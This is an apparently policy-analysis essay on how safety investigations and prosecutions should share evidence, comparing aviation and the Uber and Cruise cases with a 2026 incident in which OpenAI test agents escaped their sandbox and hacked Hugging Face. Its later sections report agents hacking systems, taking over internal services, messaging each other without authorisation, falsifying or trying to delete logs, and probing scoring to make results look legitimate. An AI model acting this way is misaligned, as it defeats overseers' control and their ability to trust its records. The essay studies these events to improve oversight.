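The requirement of a concrete danger excludes fewer cases than it seems to, because a near miss can meet it. A Swiss court later found that the April 2013 near miss, in which a controller cleared the wrong Ryanair aircraft to climb, was a concrete danger. The controller was convicted of negligence, so prosecution under Schubert's proposal would have required clear evidence that the negligence was gross.

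### A slip, a shortcut and a false record

The Belgian pilot Rudy Pont gave Dutch prosecutors an example of a slip. A pilot in Japan meant to unlock the cockpit door, pressed a similar control by mistake and almost turned the aircraft upside down with passengers on board. The danger was extreme, but the pilot did not knowingly take a risk. Article 16, the Dutch instruction, the joint resolution and Schubert's proposal would all protect this pilot from prosecution, and redesigning the panel would do more for safety than a trial. The judgement should be the same if the aircraft had crashed, because the pilot would have made the same mistake. A prosecutor would then face far more pressure to bring charges, however.

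A shortcut that managers tolerate is harder to classify. Suppose the mechanics on a night shift have stopped doing a second check of the bolts because they never have time, and the supervisor knows. A mechanic who skips the check breaks a rule on purpose. If "wilful misconduct" covers any deliberate breach, the mechanic loses the protection of Article 16. If the term requires knowing that the breach is dangerous, a mechanic who has seen the check skipped for years without trouble probably keeps that protection.

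Dutch prosecutors looked at the company in a comparable case. In 2020 a helicopter landed at a castle for a television show, which provincial rules did not allow. The company had given the pilot a form stating that everything was in order, and its earlier assignments had gone well. Prosecutors dropped the case against the pilot, although the pilot was formally required to check, and the company accepted a €2,000 settlement. Prosecutors should treat the night shift the same way and start with the supervisor and the company, who created the shortcut and could have ended it, unless the mechanic knew of a particular reason to think the bolts were unsafe.

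Falsifying a record is usually the clearest case for prosecution. A mechanic who signs for a check that never happened deceives everyone who later relies on the signature, and the threat of punishment may well influence that choice. The Dutch service treats forged pilots' licences as flight safety cases for this reason. It also took a Belgian pilot to court after a near-collision at Hilversum in 2019. The pilot blamed a bird strike and produced handwritten statements from witnesses who claimed to have wiped off the blood. Questioning the witnesses discredited his account, and the judge fined him €2,000, half of it suspended.

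But on the night shift, the shortcut and the false record may be the same act, since someone still has to sign for the second check. It then matters whom the signature was meant to deceive. If the supervisor knew nobody had done the check and wanted the form signed anyway, the supervisor is at least as much to blame as the mechanic.

Prosecuting false records can also keep safety problems hidden. A mechanic who regrets a false signature cannot safely report it, because Article 16 does not protect wilful misconduct, so the airline may never learn that the bolts need checking. But protecting every such report would be worse, because anyone about to be caught could escape punishment by filing one first.

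### Someone has to investigate first

All these tests depend on what the person knew and intended, which nobody can reliably tell from the wreckage or a short report. Someone has to investigate before anyone knows whether to involve a prosecutor. Schubert's proposal is circular if read strictly, because it would require clear evidence of gross negligence before the investigation that could produce that evidence.

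The Dutch rules avoid circularity by using two thresholds. Suspicion of gross negligence is enough to investigate, but a prosecution requires actual gross negligence or intent. The prosecution service accepts that a suspicion may turn out to be unfounded, so some people who made honest mistakes will become suspects for a time. At a safety meeting in Breda in 2023, an audience member objected that "being a suspect is not compatible with Just Culture". Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh reply that an investigation can also clear a suspect, and that prosecutors may drop a case afterwards. This is true, but in the Schiphol case the damage to reporting probably began before the final verdict.

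The first threshold can fail too, because the ABL has to judge from a report. A 77-year-old pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft with 11 people on board. The ABL saw no reason to suspect gross negligence and did not tell prosecutors. More than a year later, a second report described a dangerous landing by the same pilot, and the ABL forwarded both. Investigators found convincing evidence of a violation in the take-off but not in the landing. The pilot gave up flying and handed in the licence, and prosecutors dismissed the case. Until then, the pilot could have kept flying even though the take-off had alarmed the regulator.

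In 2009 a Dutch group of aviation safety experts proposed that when the inspectorate suspected gross negligence, it should first ask a small committee of aviation and legal experts whether to tell prosecutors. The cabinet did not change the law but agreed to consider a committee like this as an adviser. Such a committee could catch mistakes like the one over the taxiway take-off, provided it could question the pilot and witnesses. But each question would bring it closer to conducting the criminal inquiry itself, and those questioned would need to know how their answers might be used.

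These filters are also weakest after a fatal crash. Police learn of it from the emergency services or the news, so the duty not to bring proceedings over facts known only from a report does not apply. Families want answers, and it is easy to suspect negligence. The Dutch instruction still limits whom prosecutors may charge, but they may have to seize evidence and question people before they can tell whether anyone was grossly negligent. Filters can keep most near misses away from prosecutors, but after a disaster the two investigations will need rules about which goes first.

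## Who investigated the Tempe crash and the Hugging Face breach

After an automated Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated at the same time. The NTSB examined the company as well as the car. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no safety agency had a mandate to conduct a similar investigation. The two companies ran their own investigations. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined part of the evidence on terms that OpenAI largely set, and state attorneys general demanded documents. No federal agency has publicly confirmed a criminal inquiry.

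### Tempe: police and the NTSB in parallel

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

Tempe police reached the scene first. The next day their chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving. By June the department had concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable. Detectives had used a search warrant to get records from the streaming service Hulu. The records showed that a television programme had been playing on Vasquez's phone until about the time of the crash.

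The NTSB had also sent a team. Vasquez told its investigators that neither of the phones in the car had been in use before the crash, and the NTSB repeated this in its preliminary report in May. The police released the Hulu records a month later, so their inquiry helped to correct the safety investigation. The NTSB also reported that the car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, which the police could not easily have worked out themselves.

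The county prosecutor had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, so the case went to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Eight months later the NTSB published its final report. The agency found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and inadequate safety culture. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

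Polk therefore decided whether to charge Uber without the most thorough account of what the company had done wrong. The NTSB's findings might not have changed the decision, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. But prosecutors who wait for the safety report can check whether it points to evidence they missed.

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The NTSB finished its investigation in 20 months, while the criminal case took more than five years. Only the safety driver was charged, which the pilots and controllers surveyed by Michaelides-Mateou and Mateou might have predicted.

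### Cruise: a crime in the report

The Cruise case shows that a company can commit an offence after an accident it did not start. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The federal road safety regulator requires companies to report such crashes. The report Cruise sent the next day left out the dragging, although its staff already knew about it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

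Prosecuting a company for an inaccurate report does little to discourage honest reporting, because an accurate report would have avoided the offence. Such a charge protects the safety investigation, as in the Dali case, where prosecutors allege false statements to the NTSB. But it works only if the law requires a report or an investigator asks a question, and if someone can later check the answer. In San Francisco, that check was possible because the taxi's own video showed the dragging.

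### The Hugging Face breach, step by step

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the officials who made each demand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who held the evidence | Who had legal power to demand it | Who had the expertise |
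|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8–13 July** | Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had records of the agents; Hugging Face had its server logs | Nobody was yet asking | Each company, for its own systems |
| **By 16 July** | Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and told the public | The same two companies | Police and the FBI, through warrants or grand jury subpoenas | Hugging Face and outside forensic specialists |
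| **20–21 July** | OpenAI found its own role, told Hugging Face and then the public | Both companies, which compared findings | The same authorities | Both companies' security staff |
| **3 August** | Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence | OpenAI | The states, if they followed the letter with subpoenas | OpenAI, its advisers, and METR and Redwood |
| **20 August** | Alabama issued a subpoena | OpenAI | Alabama, under its consumer protection law | The same people |
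| **26 August** | OpenAI published its report; METR and Redwood published theirs | OpenAI, which had shown the researchers part of it | METR and Redwood had no such power | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| **9 September** | Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions | OpenAI | Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but the letter only asked | OpenAI, with the researchers able to check part of the answers |
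| **September to early November** | California and then Delaware served subpoenas | OpenAI | Both states | OpenAI, unless the states hired their own experts |
| **16 November** | California sued | OpenAI | California, through the court | Experts whom either side calls |

At Tempe, the NTSB had legal power, technical expertise and independence from Uber. After the Hugging Face breach, nobody had all three. OpenAI had the evidence and the expertise to interpret it, but it was investigating itself. The states could compel OpenAI to hand over documents but depended on it to explain them. METR and Redwood could interpret the evidence themselves, but had to wait for OpenAI to supply it.

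### How the two companies worked out what had happened

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who had attacked it. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the evidence in its possession.

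OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading about the break-in, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about a different set of agents, which had attacked OpenAI's own systems. While looking into that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had replaced after the theft, and it had also found one of OpenAI's server names during its own inquiry.

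The two companies therefore identified the source by comparing evidence, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. There is no public sign that police or the FBI helped. Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI deserves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's chronology starts with its own alert and treats Hugging Face's information as confirmation. An independent investigator with both companies' logs could quickly determine which account is right.

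OpenAI also had to contain the agents, and containment can destroy evidence. On 20 July its staff shut down the agents' means of communication and removed accounts the agents had created. They also reinstalled software on compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI preserved some files and storage, and later moved the main model involved to restricted storage instead of deleting it. OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the compromised machines before reinstalling their software.

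OpenAI had good reason to act fast, just as rescuers may move wreckage to reach the injured. But it did most of this two weeks before any attorney general told it to preserve evidence, when it alone decided what a later investigator could see.

Some of the most important evidence concerns decisions people made. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during one of the tests, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and preserved its storage, but resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the activity that led to the break-in. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

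A safety investigator would ask what the people on call could see on 27 June, who had trained them, and whether anyone felt pressure to keep the test running, and a prosecutor would ask much the same questions. So far the public has only OpenAI's brief account of those decisions and California's allegation that the company ignored or missed the signs.

### What the attorneys general and Congress asked for

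In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. They warned that a court could penalise the company if it lost evidence and a lawsuit followed. They also told it not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing and asked it to stop running tests of this kind until it could show that it controlled them.

One of the 11 categories covered any internal review or investigation of the break-in. In aviation, much of that material would be a protected safety record. OpenAI's engineers had no such protection. The company could still claim legal privilege over some of the material, because it had hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. This privilege belongs to the company and covers legal work. It was not designed to help an engineer speak freely to someone trying to prevent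 the next incident, and American courts do not always accept it for technical investigations.

Alabama went further. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents in response to 16 requests under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, and to list anything it withheld as privileged. Several requests quoted OpenAI's own blog post about the incident, so the company's voluntary disclosure helped the state decide what to demand. A company that had said nothing would probably have faced even broader requests, though.

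In its eighth request, Alabama asked for the name of every employee, officer or agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request had no date limit and covered tests unrelated to Hugging Face. It also suggests that the request complements the earlier demand to protect whistleblowers. The state would need names to find out whether managers had ignored warnings. But engineers who raise a concern quietly may not want a prosecutor's office to have their names, even if their employer is not allowed to punish them. Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB had the same worry about the Boeing workers in the door-plug case. An investigator could reduce the problem by first asking for the warnings with names removed, then seeking only the names that turned out to matter.

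Members of Congress could also ask for information, but they had less power to get it. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) on 10 August, 29 House members asked OpenAI to publish its logs and say whether it had shared anything with law enforcement. Publishing the logs in full could have given other attackers methods that work, which is a good reason to let an investigator examine such evidence in private.

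Senator Hawley put questions to OpenAI a month later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour, and that he wanted answers by 1 October. OpenAI had described the continued tests in a report two weeks earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Hawley as citing "new, disturbing evidence" but does not make clear whether he meant that report.

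In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's change of corporate structure and decided not to object, after securing what *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) called action on safety. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that the state had served an investigative subpoena.

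California sued OpenAI two weeks later, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court order changing the company's practices, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

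### No confirmed federal criminal inquiry

All the state actions announced so far are civil. Alabama is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law, and California is seeking an order and money. The congressional inquiries cannot lead directly to criminal charges either.

There is little evidence of a federal criminal inquiry. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. The attorneys general identified the FBI as the recipient. But Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was when it made the report, so the report does not show that the FBI later investigated OpenAI or anyone who worked there. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported on 23 July that the FBI would not comment.

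Criminal investigators often say nothing until they bring charges, so the FBI's silence is not evidence either way. An engineer at OpenAI would have known in July that a company had reported the attack as a crime, but could not have known whether the FBI was looking for a defendant. A lawyer would probably have advised the engineer to be careful in either case.

In practice, the safety investigation had first access to the evidence, though no rule gave it priority. OpenAI was investigating itself on its own premises, and METR and Redwood were already there at its invitation when the first demand from a state arrived. If federal agents had come with a warrant on 22 July, no law would have entitled the outside researchers to copies of what the agents seized.

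### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

The three outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details their terms. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

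OpenAI set the period the researchers could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' first unauthorised messages to each other in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. Almost every transcript the researchers read, recording an agent's reasoning and actions, dated from 7 July or later. They also could not assess how OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned fixes would work.

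Within those limits, the researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this search might have missed things, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They estimated that the material they ended up with covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board that week.

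Under its agreement with the researchers, OpenAI also had to let them describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other nonpublic information from the published report. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The researchers also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation can propose findings but cannot remove the board's.

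METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The NTSB does not face this pressure because it does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

The evidence was less trustworthy than a flight recorder. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no sign that an agent had successfully rewritten a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the board.

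The researchers could not read millions of words in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, although it powered only about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. It would have been safer to use a different developer's model, or to run two unrelated models on the same transcripts and compare the results, if OpenAI had permitted it.

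Even so, the outside investigation corrected an important mistake by the attorneys general, who had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key for their test. METR and Redwood found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their results look legitimate. Protecting the answers better would therefore have done little to remove the motive.

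The researchers' seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, whether the test encouraged cheating, and what the agents did, thought and tried to hide. None was about the decisions of OpenAI's staff. This is the largest gap compared with Tempe, where the NTSB explained the car's software and then asked why Uber had supervised its drivers so poorly. Independent investigators of the break-in have explained the agents' behaviour, but not the company's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

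### Whether legal exposure changed what OpenAI disclosed

There is no public evidence that the threat of legal action made OpenAI disclose less about the break-in. It announced its role on 21 July, the day after discovering it. By the end of the month, before the attorneys general wrote to it, OpenAI had promised a fuller account within weeks (Fortune, 2026). On 5 August, two days after their letter, its staff gave a public talk about the incident at a security conference. The full report came out six days after Alabama issued its subpoena.

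Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not answer her question about the instructions. METR attributed several of the redactions in its report to intellectual property. A company might have made the same omissions for commercial or security reasons even if no state had been investigating, so the omissions do not show that lawyers were the cause.

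California's complaint comes closest to an accusation of this kind. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has decided who is right. If true, the allegation would show that OpenAI resisted an opponent's demands, which is common in legal disputes, but not that engineers told METR less or that the published report would otherwise have been fuller.

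According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office, in response to the state's questions, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A voluntary report on one incident might not have included that information.

No one has reported that an OpenAI engineer refused an interview, or stopped raising concerns, after Alabama asked for names. The METR researchers found the staff they met forthcoming. But they spoke only to people OpenAI made available, and two of their three visits took place before or within days of the first letter from the states. Earlier drafts of OpenAI's report, with its lawyers' comments, would be much better evidence. California may ask for them in its lawsuit, though OpenAI could probably withhold the legal advice as privileged.

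## What AI incident laws say about evidence and prosecution

None of the main AI incident laws in the United States or the European Union specifies whether safety investigators or police get access to the evidence first. Most only require a developer to notify an authority within a set time. Some also restrict what the developer may do to the system afterwards, or how the government may use the report. Several bills in Congress would add to these rules, but they deal much more with reporting deadlines than with the logs and engineers an investigator would need.

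### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the three laws define the term identically, as covering four kinds of event. Three involve harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

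The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Writing in July 2026, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of that category's conditions. They could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR and Redwood later found that some agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete records of their actions, so deception is now easier to show.

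KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion for evaluations differently, and their reading fits the wording better. They think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

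They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Agents that can hack on their own are more dangerous, but so are most models that improve on their predecessors, and a break-in without injuries is far less severe than mass death. A developer also has to judge whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report, and often only an investigation could answer those questions.

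Developers have to disclose little even about a reportable incident. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the public need not be told. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a deadline of 72 hours. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. One sentence saying that agents had left a test environment and entered another company's servers would probably be enough for the statement.

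A prosecutor would learn little from an SB 53 incident report beyond the fact that something had happened. But SB 53 does not stop a prosecutor from using the report against the developer, and it does not require the developer to preserve the incident logs. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers so they can ask for details they did not foresee needing. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

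### The European Union's AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

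The provider must then investigate the incident. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes. This resembles the European aviation rule on destructive tests but is much weaker, because it requires only notice, not agreement. A provider could start retraining the model minutes after informing the authority.

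The rule also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation. OpenAI reinstalled software on compromised machines on 20 July to try to contain the agents, so a similar step by a provider of a high-risk system might fall outside the rule. The authority that receives the notice is a product regulator, and Article 73 does not require it to let the police make a copy first.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

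Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it has no equivalent of the rule on alterations. It is also unclear how far Article 55 covers unreleased models, such as the one that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential to protect, among other things, trade secrets and the conduct of criminal proceedings. It does not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. A prosecutor with the power to demand an incident report can therefore still do so, without a court having to apply a balancing test like the one in Annex 13.

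Reports may also reach other countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They see this as a way for American officials to learn about dangerous models, but a developer's lawyer might worry that a report filed in the EU could reach an American investigator.

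### What American law does with reports of cyberattacks

Congress has already written stronger protection for companies that report cyberattacks. Its Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, allows subpoenas for organisations that do not comply, and requires companies to preserve relevant data. The deadline and subpoenas also appeared in a Senate version described by PubKGroup. These duties begin only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule, and it missed the October 2025 deadline for doing so.

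CIRCIA bars courts and regulators from admitting as evidence a report or any document written solely to prepare it. Regulators generally may not bring an enforcement action based on information they have only from the report. A company has less protection if it provides information only after CISA issues a subpoena. If its answers suggest grounds for prosecution, CISA may pass them to the Attorney General, who may use them to prosecute.

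Suppose a water company finds that an intruder got in with a password nobody had changed for six years. If the company reports this within 72 hours, the regulator cannot fine it based on the report. If it doesn't report and CISA has to subpoena the information, prosecutors could use the company's answer in a criminal case against it. CIRCIA therefore gives managers a reason to report promptly, which SB 53 does not.

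But CIRCIA treats the reporting company as a crime victim and expressly allows the government to use reports to prosecute the attacker. A report from Hugging Face about the break-in by OpenAI's agents could help prosecutors build a case against OpenAI. OpenAI could be both victim and suspect, because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Either company would have duties under CIRCIA only if CISA's rule counted it as part of critical infrastructure.

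### The Cyber Safety Review Board

For a few years the United States also had a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that investigated major cyberattacks without looking for someone to blame. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Senator Gary Peters compared its job to the NTSB's.

The board lacked most of what makes the NTSB effective. It was created by executive order rather than statute and could not issue subpoenas. Its members came from technology companies and federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the FBI. An engineer who spoke frankly to the board would therefore have been speaking to colleagues of the people who might open a criminal inquiry.

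The Department of Homeland Security tried to establish the board in law by sending Congress a draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). Witnesses at the January 2024 hearing disagreed about subpoenas. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called them "a basic and useful mechanism" for cases in which companies have profits to protect. Congress did not pass the bill.

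In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of American telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the board that May, according to MLex's *Democratic US senators call on DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025). If the board had still existed in July 2026, it could have asked OpenAI for its logs, but OpenAI could have refused or set conditions, as it did with METR and Redwood.

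### The reporting bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would give developers of designated models seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce any attempt by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, even if no harm followed. They would also have to report serious near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented harm. The bill exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately elicits in a test, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable.

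Like CIRCIA, the bill would keep the report, and anything created solely to prepare it, out of civil and criminal cases against the developer. The Secretary could share the report with law enforcement, subject to the same limits. Prosecutors could bring a case using information they obtained independently of the report. These limits come close to derivative-use immunity, although the bill does not specify who must prove where the evidence came from.

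The bill gives this protection to "the covered model developer that submitted the report", meaning the company. Suppose OpenAI reported that an on-call engineer had dismissed an alert. Prosecutors could not use the report against OpenAI, but nothing in the bill would stop them from using it against the engineer. Australian transport law instead protects individuals who answer investigators, but not their employers. An engineer who understood the American bill would have good reason not to help write the report. Moran could fix this by extending the protection to every person the report describes.

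The bill also imposes no duty to preserve evidence. An internal analysis written partly to repair the system might not be protected either, because the company would not have created it solely for the report. Companies would then have an incentive to write one frank document for the government and a vaguer one for their own engineers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses evidence preservation. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Lieu's office promised that the bill would "preserve forensic records so we actually learn from failures".

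The text would require less. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could decide that an incident had occurred and order the developer to act, for example by shutting the system down. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what it did, only after such an order. In July 2026 OpenAI began wiping compromised machines on the day it discovered its role, so an order would almost certainly have come too late to preserve them. The preservation duty also does not mention staff messages, which would show what people knew.

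The bill might not have applied to the breach, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the drafters are unlikely to have had it in mind. The bill would exempt reports from public records requests but would not limit how prosecutors use them.

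The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the shortest general deadline of the three. A developer would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if death or serious injury was imminent. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles the one in the state laws, but includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt.

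That change could have mattered in July 2026. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, which the bill does not define, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, the day the agents began the activity that led to the break-in. The report would have come too late to stop the tests from resuming on 7 July, but the government would have known about the problem before Hugging Face did.

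The bill calls its reporting channel confidential, and only officials who need the information could see the reports. However, state attorneys general, who have subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, could opt in to receive them. The bill's rules on reporting do not bar them from using a report in a case against the company that filed it. A developer's lawyers would probably treat every report as possible evidence against the company and keep it as short as the regulations allowed.

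| | Deadline | Evidence the developer must keep | Limits on using the report against the developer | Who could demand more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (in force)** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty to keep incident logs | None | Nobody, under the reporting rules |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73 (largely postponed)** | 2 to 15 days | No investigation that alters the system without notice to the authorities | Confidentiality, subject to national criminal law | Market surveillance authorities |
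| **CIRCIA (depends on CISA's rule)** | 72 hours | Relevant data | Not admissible; regulators generally cannot rely on it alone | CISA, by subpoena |
| **AI Incident Reporting Act (bill)** | 7 days | None | Not usable in civil or criminal cases against the company | Secretary of Commerce, by subpoena |
| **AI Kill Switch Act (bill)** | 15 days | Weights and telemetry, after an order | None | Homeland Security, by subpoena |
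| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules | Nobody, under the reporting rules |

### The proposed investigation boards

A reporting law can work without a priority rule because the government only has to receive a document. An investigation board needs such a rule much more because it would want the same servers and witnesses as the FBI.

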